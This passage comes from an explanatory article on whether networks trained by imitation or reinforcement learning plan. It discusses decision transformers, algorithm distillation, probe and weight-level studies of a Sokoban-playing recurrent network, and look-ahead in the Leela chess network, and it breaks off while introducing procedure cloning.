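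Their remedy, ESPER, won 81 percent. It sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. It then replaces each episode's return with the average for its group. In the first example, all gambles would get the label −17, whether they won or lost, and the highest return a user could request would be 1. Paster and colleagues also prove that a clone can reliably achieve a requested result only if the result carries no information about chance events.

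A random expert makes this problem worse because it accepts a gamble worth −17 as often as it takes any other action. A skilled player rarely accepts that gamble, so its recordings contain few lucky wins.

### Rare results

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also derived how much an ideal clone can fall short of the request. Let α be the smallest probability, over the possible starting states, that the expert's episodes achieve the requested return. Let q be the greatest chance that a step has an unexpected outcome. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and the user lowers the request as rewards come in, then

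$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return} \;\le\; q\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)T^2$$

For T = 10, q = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. In a world with no randomness, such as the maze, q is zero and the clone gets exactly what the user requests, provided the expert sometimes achieved it. For a request that the expert almost never achieves, 1/α is very large, so the bound guarantees nothing.

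With a limited number of recordings, rare results are hard to learn to reproduce even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and at each step one of two buttons gives a point. A random player gets all 20 points about once in a million episodes, and the best of 1,000 episodes typically has 17. Yet a few dozen episodes are enough to show which button gives the point at each step, if each step is examined separately. Methods based on dynamic programming use the recordings this way, building up the value of a long plan from the values of single steps. A decision transformer learns from the returns of whole episodes, so it has to extrapolate when asked for 20 points. It may extrapolate correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. Chen and colleagues found that requesting a higher return than any in the data raised the score on some Atari games, while Brandfonbrener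 and colleagues constructed a problem in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the horizon.

They also tested this with a point that moves around a plane. The expert moved randomly with a drift toward the upper right, and the reward was 1 inside a central goal region. When each step in a surrounding ring gave a reward of −1, nearly all walks that reached the goal lost more in the ring than they gained in the goal. Clones conditioned on return never learned to get a positive score. When the reward instead increased gradually toward the goal, the clones did well, because ordinary random walks then contained information about which way to go.

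The walks in these tests came from the same process, and only the rewards differed. How much a user can gain from a random expert therefore depends heavily on the rewards.

### Joining parts of different episodes

Suppose some recordings go from A to B, others go from B to C, and a user wants to travel from A to C. RL researchers call the ability to combine such recordings stitching. Temporal-difference (TD) learning can stitch, at least in small problems, because it estimates each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of decision transformers.

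Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested it with two sets of recordings. One set began at the start and moved upward past a wall, and the other began on the left and moved to the goal. A clone given only its current position followed the first set until the two met, then turned toward the goal. A decision transformer, which was also given its own past, kept going up, as every recording from the start had done. This resembles the failures of clones with history in the previous section, where past behavior helped predict the recorded actions more than it helped with the task.

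When Brandfonbrener and colleagues added recordings that moved to the right from the start, the clone without history failed too. Its earlier success had depended on the expert tending to move upward, and the requested result had made little difference until the clone reached positions covered by the second set of recordings.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains why more data may not help. If several experts each stay in their own part of a maze, no recording connects a start in one part with a goal in another, however many recordings there are. Ordinary generalization covers new examples of the same kind, but a start and a goal that never occur together are a different kind. In the paper's mazes, decision transformers and a simpler method that ignores history both struggled with such pairs. Ten times as much data barely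 improved the decision transformer, and extra layers had no effect.

Changing the labels did help. Ghugare and colleagues took a step from a recording that led from A to B, found another recording that passed near B, and replaced the goal B with C, a later point in that second recording. The network then learns that the first step toward B is also a good first step toward C. This raised success rates by a factor of up to 2.5. In one task, two experts each fetched a different key, and the user requested a return of 2, which required fetching both keys. The new labels generally helped there too, but the method needs a way to measure which states are close together.

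This analysis makes the result from random walks on a graph less surprising. The gap that Ghugare and colleagues describe arises when several experts behave differently. If a single walker without memory made all the recordings, it could have taken any path made of possible steps. With enough walks, any start and goal that the walker can connect will appear together in the same walk, so a random expert can be better for this purpose than a group of specialists.

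Plain conditioning still had this limitation as of 2025. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) gets clones to stitch, but it does so by estimating the probability of reaching a goal and adding a step that maximizes it, which is part of what RL does.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, found that agents that learned values from complete returns could stitch experience together to some extent, as TD agents can. The agents moved boxes between neighboring quarters of a grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The size of the network mattered more than the choice between the two methods, and all the methods became unreliable as the number of boxes grew. Unlike clones, these agents learned values and collected their own experience,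 so their gains from larger networks may not carry over.

### Inside a decision transformer

Changing the requested return changes a decision transformer's behavior without retraining, so it can adapt to a rule change that a lookup table can't. For example, it might learn from random games of tic-tac-toe labeled as wins, draws and losses. If the rules then change so that three in a row loses, a user can request a loss, and the clone will favor moves that tended to let the opponent complete a row. It can do this without looking ahead. But it can only pursue outcomes recorded in the labels, so no request will make it collect corners.

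To follow Bayes' rule, the network needs to estimate how likely each action is to lead to the requested return. Chen and colleagues looked for such estimates in the key-and-door task by training a version that also predicted its return. Its estimated chance of success changed as events happened in the episode, and its attention concentrated on the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door. The network had therefore learned which events matter for the result. Attention shows where a network gets information but not how it uses it, so this is weak evidence about the computation. It is also no evidence of search, because an association between having the key and probably succeeding is enough to explain these results.

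The formula also implies that requesting a particular return often has no effect. If every action in a state leads to that return equally often, the clone chooses actions in the same proportions as the expert. In one small decision transformer trained on a gridworld, a wall on the agent's left made the model favor moving forward or right before the requested return had entered the computation.

Engineers who want a model like this to plan can add planning explicitly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues contrast the decision transformer with the Trajectory Transformer, which chooses actions by planning inside its learned model. The search is part of the program around the network, so cloning didn't produce it.

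### Copying a learner

A decision transformer can repeat good results from its recordings, but it doesn't get better with practice. Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained clones that do (*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, 2022) by having them copy a learning process instead of a finished expert. They recorded an RL algorithm's entire training on each of many tasks, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards of the preceding episodes, using the ordinary cloning loss with a longer history as input.

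Because the learner keeps improving, its next action tends to be slightly better than its recent ones. A network that predicts the learner accurately therefore has to model both how the learner currently behaves and how it will improve. When such a network acts in a new task, its own episodes fill the history, and it continues them with better ones without any change to its weights.

One test was a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with an invisible goal. The agent knew its position but could learn where the goal was only by getting a reward there. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories and compared two clones with the same network. The clone of the learning histories explored, found the goal and returned to it in later episodes. The clone of finished experts mostly failed to explore or improve. Laskin and colleagues found the same difference in a room with a hidden key and a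 hidden door, where most of the test tasks were new, and in a three-dimensional maze that the agent saw as images.

The finished experts fail as teachers because they already know where the goal is, so their recordings never show a search for it (the imitation gap). The learner, like the clone, started without knowing where the goal was, so its history shows how to search for it.

Laskin and colleagues also started both clones from recordings of a half-trained policy. The clone of finished experts stayed at about the level of those recordings, while the clone of learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. The second clone showed signs of improvement once its input covered about one full episode, and it needed two to four episodes to become nearly optimal. A shorter history doesn't show how later behavior improves on earlier behavior.

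The clones learned new tasks in fewer episodes than the algorithm they copied, although the algorithm's final scores were slightly higher. Part of the reason is that the original algorithm ran many copies of the agent in parallel and pooled their experience. Each copy's history therefore shows faster progress than it could have made from its own episodes, and a single clone reproduces that pace. Laskin and colleagues got a similar speedup from a single agent's history by keeping only every tenth episode.

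The optimization in algorithm distillation comes from the RL algorithm, which used rewards to change its policy. Each intermediate policy may have simply mapped observations to actions without comparing alternatives. The improvement appears in the order of the episodes. If someone shuffled them, a clone might still infer the goal's location from the rewards, but it would presumably settle near the learner's average performance instead of its best.

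The network pursues reward in tasks it has never seen, which might make it a mesa-optimizer, but this evidence is behavioral, and some policies that improve are very simple. Suppose a prize stays behind the same one of two doors for ten episodes, and a learner tries doors until it finds the prize. A clone with memory could learn to repeat a choice that found the prize and switch after one that didn't. Its reward would average 0.5 in the first episode and 1 in every later one, even though it never searched over plans. Laskin and colleagues' hardest tasks require more than this, but their clones may still have learned a longer set of rules for exploring and returning.

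One of their tests suggests that the learned procedure is fairly general. They copied an algorithm that chooses among ten slot machines by a formula favoring machines with high or uncertain average payoffs. The good machines were odd-numbered 95 percent of the time in training and even-numbered 95 percent of the time in the test. The clone did nearly as well as the original algorithm, while a clone of finished experts did poorly. The first clone therefore hadn't merely memorized that odd-numbered machines pay well.

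The method adds nothing if the expert never learns. A random player's actions don't depend on its earlier rewards, so training on its complete history doesn't teach a clone to use them either, and the clone will play as randomly in its thousandth episode as in its first. A decision transformer could still learn to reach a goal from the same recordings, because its user selects the good results that the player reached by chance.

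## How planning is detected inside a network trained by RL

A policy can adapt, and even improve with practice, without comparing possible futures, so researchers can rarely tell from behavior alone whether it plans. They can instead look inside the network, which they have done most thoroughly for networks trained by RL to play the puzzle game Sokoban. That work sets the standard of evidence for claims about clones.

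### Sokoban and the effect of waiting

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In the version used here, the playable area is 8 by 8 squares. The agent gets a point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses a point for each box it pushes off one, gets 10 points for finishing, and gets a small penalty for every step.

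Most of the research concerns a network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The usual version has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the values there with those of neighboring squares, using small sets of weights called kernels. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The memory carries over from one move to the next. The DRC is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure.

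If a network plans, extra computing time before it acts should help. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* by holding the agent still at the start of each level while the network kept running. Six of these "thinking steps" let it solve an extra 4.7 percent of levels. They helped most on levels with long solutions and on levels where pushing a box onto a target too early prevents the agent from solving the rest.

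The agent also gave itself extra computing time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though every step reduced its reward. When the researchers replaced these circles with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of how reward alone can produce "thinking", by which it means changes the agent makes to its own internal state that improve its later choice of action.

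Waiting would also help a network that applied rules of thumb, if the rules took several ticks to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't rule this out.

### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a DRC trained on 250 million transitions, or single steps of the game. It solved 97.3 percent of levels it had never seen. They count a network as planning if it

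1. forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions,
2. evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
3. acts on the result.

Researchers look for plans with probes, watch how the plans change from tick to tick, and then alter a plan to see whether the network's behavior changes to match.

### Reading future moves from the network's memory

A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from a network's internal activations. Bush and colleagues trained two kinds. One predicts, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it again before the level ends, and in which direction. The other predicts whether the agent will push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers come from letting the agent play the level to the end.

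The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers at the square in question and have 160 weights, so they can hardly compute a route themselves. For comparison, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw board. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe that always gave that answer would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. The table shows the average F1 score over the five answers, where 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the network's three layers.

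| What the probe reads | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network's memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Network's memory, 3 × 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

Reading nine squares instead of one helps a probe much more on the raw board than on the network's memory, so the network seems to store each prediction at the square it concerns. But the raw-board probe reads just a small part of the level, so its lower score shows only that the network has gathered information from elsewhere on the board, which it could do without planning.

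Bush and colleagues also used probes to look for a simple list of the next ten moves. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. Judging by linear probes, any plan the network has looks more like a map covered in arrows than a list of moves.

### Watching a plan form

Reading the probes after every tick produces a series of these maps. On levels built for the purpose, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have shut the agent out, and a few ticks later showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In another, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them going to a different target.

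These examples are weaker evidence than a measurement because the researchers chose them by hand and a reader has to interpret them. One measurement covered 1,000 episodes with five thinking steps (15 ticks) each, and the maps predicted the agent's later behavior better as the ticks went by.

Another used levels with a trap. The agent starts next to a box that it can push straight onto a target, but the target is in the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. The obvious push blocks the corridor for good. If the network works its way back from the far end a few squares at a time, longer corridors should require more thinking time, and they did:

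| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Bush and colleagues also changed some levels partway through, much like blocking a corridor in a maze that a clone has learned. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the map changed to show a route around it. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the map changed in only some levels. The network even formed routes from boxes to targets on boards with no agent.

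### Changing the plan to change the behavior

A probe recognizes "left", for example, by multiplying the numbers at a square by a list of weights. Adding those weights to the memory at that square makes the reading stronger:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

Here g is the network's memory at square (x, y), and w_k is the probe's list of weights for answer k. If the network uses the same information as the probe, its behavior should change to match.

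The main test used 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random weights of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

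| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance can make the agent leave the short route. The evidence is therefore the difference between the two rates, which is large for the agent's path in every layer but modest for the box's route in the first layer.

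A further test on 200 trap levels is more informative because the intervention specified only part of the solution. Without thinking time, the network solved none of these levels. Bush and colleagues then wrote one arrow at the corridor entrance, meaning that the agent would step in there. Writing the arrow in the second layer was highly successful. The agent pushed the box out of the way and went in, although the arrow concerned only the agent's own path. The network must have used the planned step to determine how to move the box.

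### What a good probe can miss

A network can predict its own future actions without having evaluated them as a plan. For example, the clone that replays a memorized list of turns never compares two routes. Its place in the list determines every later turn, so a probe could read its whole route in advance. Moving it to another place in the list would change its route, so it could also pass an intervention test.

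Unlike this clone, the Sokoban network finds routes in levels it has never seen, replaces them when a wall appears, and takes longer when the relevant consequence is farther away. These results make it very unlikely that the network is following a stored route. They are weaker evidence against a large set of rules for revising routes, since such rules might also need several ticks.

A probe can also read information that the network doesn't use. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how well each probe predicted the future and how often an intervention based on it had the intended effect:

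| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 43.7% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 0.72 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but using it to steer the agent had almost no effect. Another probe recovered the network's own estimate of future reward almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares the agent would step on. A reader could easily mistake that result for evidence of an internal score for plans.

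The researchers' interventions generally failed to make the agent push a box against a wall where it would be stuck for good. When they counted an intervention as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate for box pushes rose to 77.8 percent. The agent's moves therefore depend on more than the arrow at a single square.

The researchers concluded that the network has a plan that causes its actions. They thought its behavior, such as performing better when given thinking steps, strongly suggested search, but their probes provided very little evidence of it. They had not found the network holding several plans at once, or anything that chose between them.

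### How the network builds its plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found much of what was missing by examining the weights of the same network, which had been trained for 2 billion steps. They looked at its channels. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels.

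Researchers identified 59 "path channels" that hold the plan. One of them is active wherever the agent will later push a box to the right. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

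Editing these channels also controlled the agent better than the probes had. For the agent's own steps, it succeeded 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent at best with a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The same problem arises when a clone brakes because the brake light is on. They say even 53.2 percent is fairly low because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and the channels for its own steps matter only when it isn't. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the network uses the information only some of the time.

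From the weights, they worked out how a plan forms:

1. **Start.** Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. **Extend.** "Plan extension kernels" pass this activation on from square to square, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker kernels link one direction to another, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight.
3. **Stop.** Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the path channels.
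4. **Backtrack.** The extension kernels carry the negative values back along a failed route and erase it, which lets another branch grow.
5. **Choose.** Channels for different directions on the same square suppress each other, and the strongest wins.

The researchers tested the last two steps by disrupting them. In a level with a dead end, they turned the negative values at the wall into positive ones. The network stopped backing out of the dead end and planned a route through the wall. They repeated this across 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan was about to fade next to a negative value. The change preserved that part in 85 percent of cases in channels for distant moves and in 49 percent in channels for near moves. In another level, the network normally dropped one of two equally good routes. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both stayed active.

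These experiments answer the objection about stored routes much more directly than probes can. The network holds alternative routes, extends them, and discards those that run into obstacles, while the rest compete. Removing the part that discards routes makes the network plan impossible ones.

The explanation also predicts failures on large boards. Training used only small boards, so the kernels are just strong enough for short routes, and on large boards the plan fades before its two ends meet. The original network couldn't solve zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares. A 20 percent increase in the weights that update its memory let it solve such levels up to 25 by 25.

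Four more networks trained from different random starting weights developed similar channels and kernels. In the main network, the competition between directions appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the way through training.

### How much of a search algorithm is there?

Taufeeque and colleagues list four components of a search algorithm. The network has some version of each, but not always a complete one.

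| Component | Found in the network | Missing or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | Channels for targets, boxes and planned moves | 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning |
| Model of what actions lead to | Kernels that shift a plan by one square per move, and negative values for impossible moves | Only parts of a full model |
| Rule for what to explore next | Extend from both ends, and go straight before turning | Why tiny, irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change the plan |
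| Value for choosing a plan | Strength of activation, with the strongest route winning | The strength doesn't track a route's length or cost |

It is also unclear how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another.

The value is the most unusual component. Every step reduces the reward, so a conventional planner would compare the lengths of the finished routes. To see whether the network does this, the researchers placed two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. So it favors the route that connects first or most strongly. In normal play this is usually the shortest, because routes grow at a limited speed. The preference for short routes comes from how the search runs, so the network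 doesn't need to represent length.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer. It clearly searches, which meets half of the definition by Hubinger and colleagues. The case is weaker for the other half, an explicitly represented objective. Targets anchor the routes, and activation acts as a kind of score, but Taufeeque and colleagues identified no separate assessment of how good a finished plan is. A strict reader of the definition could call this a search procedure whose objective is partly built into its mechanics, as the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees is built into a thermostat's bent metal strip.

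### Other networks and other games

The DRC's repeated ticks suit it to planning, but they aren't essential for it. Bush and colleagues trained one version with nine layers and one tick per move, and another with one layer and nine ticks. After 100 million transitions, the nine-layer version solved 94.2 percent of new levels and the one-layer version solved 84.9 percent. In both, the researchers could read plans, watch them improve during thinking steps, and redirect the agent by changing them. The nine-layer version held clear plans only in some of its later layers.

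They also obtained preliminary results for a residual network, which has no memory and passes each board once through 24 blocks of layers. Its plans became more accurate over successive blocks, with readings of the box routes improving until about the tenth block and readings of the agent's path until about the sixteenth, as if the network computed the box routes first. Interventions in the first block redirected it very reliably. All these networks keep their information in a grid that matches the board, which makes routes easier to find and probably easier to compute. All of them learned from reward, and none of these studies trained a clone on the same levels for comparison.

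There is less evidence of planning outside Sokoban, apart from signs of look-ahead in chess networks. In a small version of Pac-Man, Bush and colleagues found little sign that a DRC represented its path for the rest of the episode. Probes did better at predicting which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. The researchers ran no interventions in this game, so the network may not use the information the probes detected.

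Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied a different kind of recurrent network in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent saw only a window of 9 by 11 squares and had to find food and water while avoiding predators. It first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to food patches, choosing among them partly by what had happened at each one before. The researchers also tested whether the agent's memory encoded where it would be later. They call the behavior "planning-like", which is suitably cautious because an agent could return to a remembered place without comparing routes, and its future position could be readable from its memory just because it moves by habit. Some of the networks also had extra training to report their own position, which would make positions easier to read.

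A recent experiment suggests that probing is the easiest part of the procedure. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) asked a team of AI agents whether a trained Sokoban network plans. The agents had no access to the internet or to the paper by Bush and colleagues. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of that paper's 11 main findings. They were better at finding readable concepts than at using them to control the network or explaining how plans form, and they missed that the network searches from both ends. The underlying models may have encountered the original paper in training, so the experiment is better evidence of which steps are hard than of how well AI can discover them unaided.

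## Copying an expert that searches

The Sokoban networks learned to plan by training on reward, so they aren't evidence that imitation can produce planning. Chess is a better test because some of its strongest networks learn by copying a search program. The program examines many continuations before choosing a move, while the network that copies it must choose in a single pass through its layers.

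### Training a network on its own search

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move (its policy) and a prediction of how the game will end. The program uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one visit at a time. It visits a move more often if the network gives it a high probability or if it leads to positions with good predicted results. The engine then plays the move with the most visits.

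The training data come from games that the engine plays against itself. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the policy learns to match each move's share of the visits. If N(s, a) is the number of visits to move a in position s, the loss is

$$-\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

This is the cloning loss with the search as the expert.

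The process as a whole is RL, because a better network guides a better search, which provides better targets for the next network. But each round of policy training is imitation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network used in most of the studies below learned from the recorded searches of an earlier model. The network isn't a pure clone, because the same 15 layers also learned to predict game results, and some of its look-ahead may come from that training.

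The copy plays well but is much weaker than the search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament in which Leela's policy alone had a rating of 2292 and Leela with 400 simulations of search per move had a rating of 2858. With that difference, the policy alone would score about 4 percent of the points against Leela with search.

### Future moves in a single pass

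Jenner and colleagues tested whether the Leela network's choice of move depends on a later move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that have one winning first move and that the network solves but a smaller version doesn't. In a typical puzzle, the player gives up a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player's follow-up wins. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers looked for the follow-up in the activations for the square where it ends.

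They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. Then they ran the network on the original board while replacing its activations at one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. Replacing the activations at the follow-up move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential square in each puzzle outside the altered square and the two moves' destinations.

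One attention head in layer 12 also often carries the information from the follow-up's destination back to the first move's destination, which is the direction planning requires. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting that single connection was enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the new square through the heads for the moving piece. In 60 percent of puzzles, this was also enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

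Finally, a probe predicted the follow-up with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights. The figure is so high partly because the network had solved every puzzle in the set, and each puzzle had a single best line. The researchers also chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead, so their results don't show how much the network uses it in ordinary positions.

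*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looks for later moves in the same network. The follow-up is the third move, counting both players' moves, and Cruz found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh. A probe for the seventh move was not very accurate, but it did better than a probe of a random network. The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move when the squares involved formed the same pattern as in the shorter puzzles, so it seems to respond to a type of sequence wherever it occurs in the line.

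Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they couldn't say whether the network compares several. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it evaluates moves by the positions they lead to.

Cruz doesn't claim to have distinguished planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might learn "sacrifice on this square, then mate on that one" as a template. Disrupting either square would then spoil the match, even if the network wasn't simulating the game. A search also depends heavily on the opponent's replies, but disrupting their squares had no significant direct effect unless the player also moved to the same square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious,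 or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### Rival moves, and solutions that the network discards

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network. They broke its activations down into features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, according to the network, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on that move's probability. The two lists shared about 13 features on average, and about three when the network gave one move a much higher probability than the other.

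Features on the same list also influenced one another far more than they influenced features on the other list. The network therefore seems to compute the support for each move separately and in parallel. Much of the comparison between moves may happen only at the output, where the move with the highest score gets the most probability. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, competing directions suppress each other while the network is still forming its plan.

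One position shows how far this can be from a search. White can checkmate immediately with the queen, which a program that looked just one move ahead would have found, but the network gave that move a probability of 29 percent and a pawn capture 36 percent. Removing a White pawn that seems unrelated to the mate raised the queen move to 92 percent, and switching off the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 91 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave defense too much weight.

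Sandmann and colleagues found many such failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They applied the network's output stage to the activations after each layer to see what the network would play if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the network had the solution at some intermediate layer but played something else, compared with 23,601 puzzles that it solved under the same selection rules.

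Look-ahead was still working in these "forgotten" puzzles. A probe could identify the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles, and the connection in layer 12 still affected the probability of the correct move. About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Later layers increasingly favored safe positions. When the researchers shifted the activations after layer 13 toward giving less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

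To check whether the expert also preferred quiet moves in these positions, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on each forgotten puzzle. It gave the solution 93 percent of its visits on average, and more visits than any other move in 99.4 percent of puzzles. The mistake therefore came from the policy, not from the search it copied. Such positions probably never occurred in training, and a preference for safe moves presumably predicts the search well in the positions that did.

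Cohen and Hutter had argued that an imitator might contain a planning subroutine whose output is only one part of its prediction. That describes this network fairly well. It computes a winning line, but habits that fit the training data also affect its prediction and can override that line.

### Learning the expert's moves or its scores

A search chooses a move and also estimates how good each alternative is. Ruoss and colleagues compared networks trained on these two kinds of output. They used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to evaluate positions from human games on Lichess. One network learned to predict Stockfish's best move, which is behavior cloning. Another learned to predict the chance of winning after each legal move, and a third learned to predict the chance of winning from the position as a whole. The table gives results for networks with 9 million parameters trained on data from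 1 million games.

| What the network predicts | Training examples | Puzzles solved | Agrees with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's best move | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| Score of the position | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Score of each legal move | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% |

The comparison favors the last network because it gets more training data. A position with 30 legal moves provides 30 scores but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks the same number of examples, the results largely confirmed that the extra data explained the last network's advantage.

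The clone also did worse than the network that scored positions, although the two had nearly the same amount of data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this is because the clone is trained only on the expert's chosen move. Suppose one move wins 60 percent of the time, another wins 59 percent, and a third loses the queen. The cloning loss penalizes the clone equally for favoring the second or the third, while a network trained on scores learns that the second is nearly as good as the first. Leela's visit counts are in between, since they also record how much the search explored the other moves.

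The programs around the networks also differ. The one around the position-scoring network searches one move deep, trying every legal move and picking the one that leaves the opponent worst off. The program around the move-scoring network also compares predicted outcomes, whereas the clone outputs its move directly. The lack of such a comparison may therefore explain part of the clone's disadvantage.

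The largest network, with 270 million parameters and trained on 15.3 billion move scores, reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It solved 95.4 percent of a larger set of puzzles. Only 1.3 percent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain its success. Stockfish, with the time limit used for labeling, solved 99.8 percent. In the tournament, Stockfish was rated 2711 and the network 2299.

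The network had learned Stockfish's judgments but could not stick to a line of play. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves get the top score, so the network might start toward one checkmate, switch to another on the next turn, and sometimes end up with a draw. A planner that remembered its line would play the next move in it. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

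### Copying the steps of a search

In all these cases, the network sees the results of a search but none of its steps. Yang proposed procedure cloning, which trains a network on the steps as well. In one test, the expert navigated grid mazes by breadth-first search, which spreads outward from the agent until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back. Yang recorded the search as a series of maps showing which squares it had visited and which move led to each. The method then has three parts:

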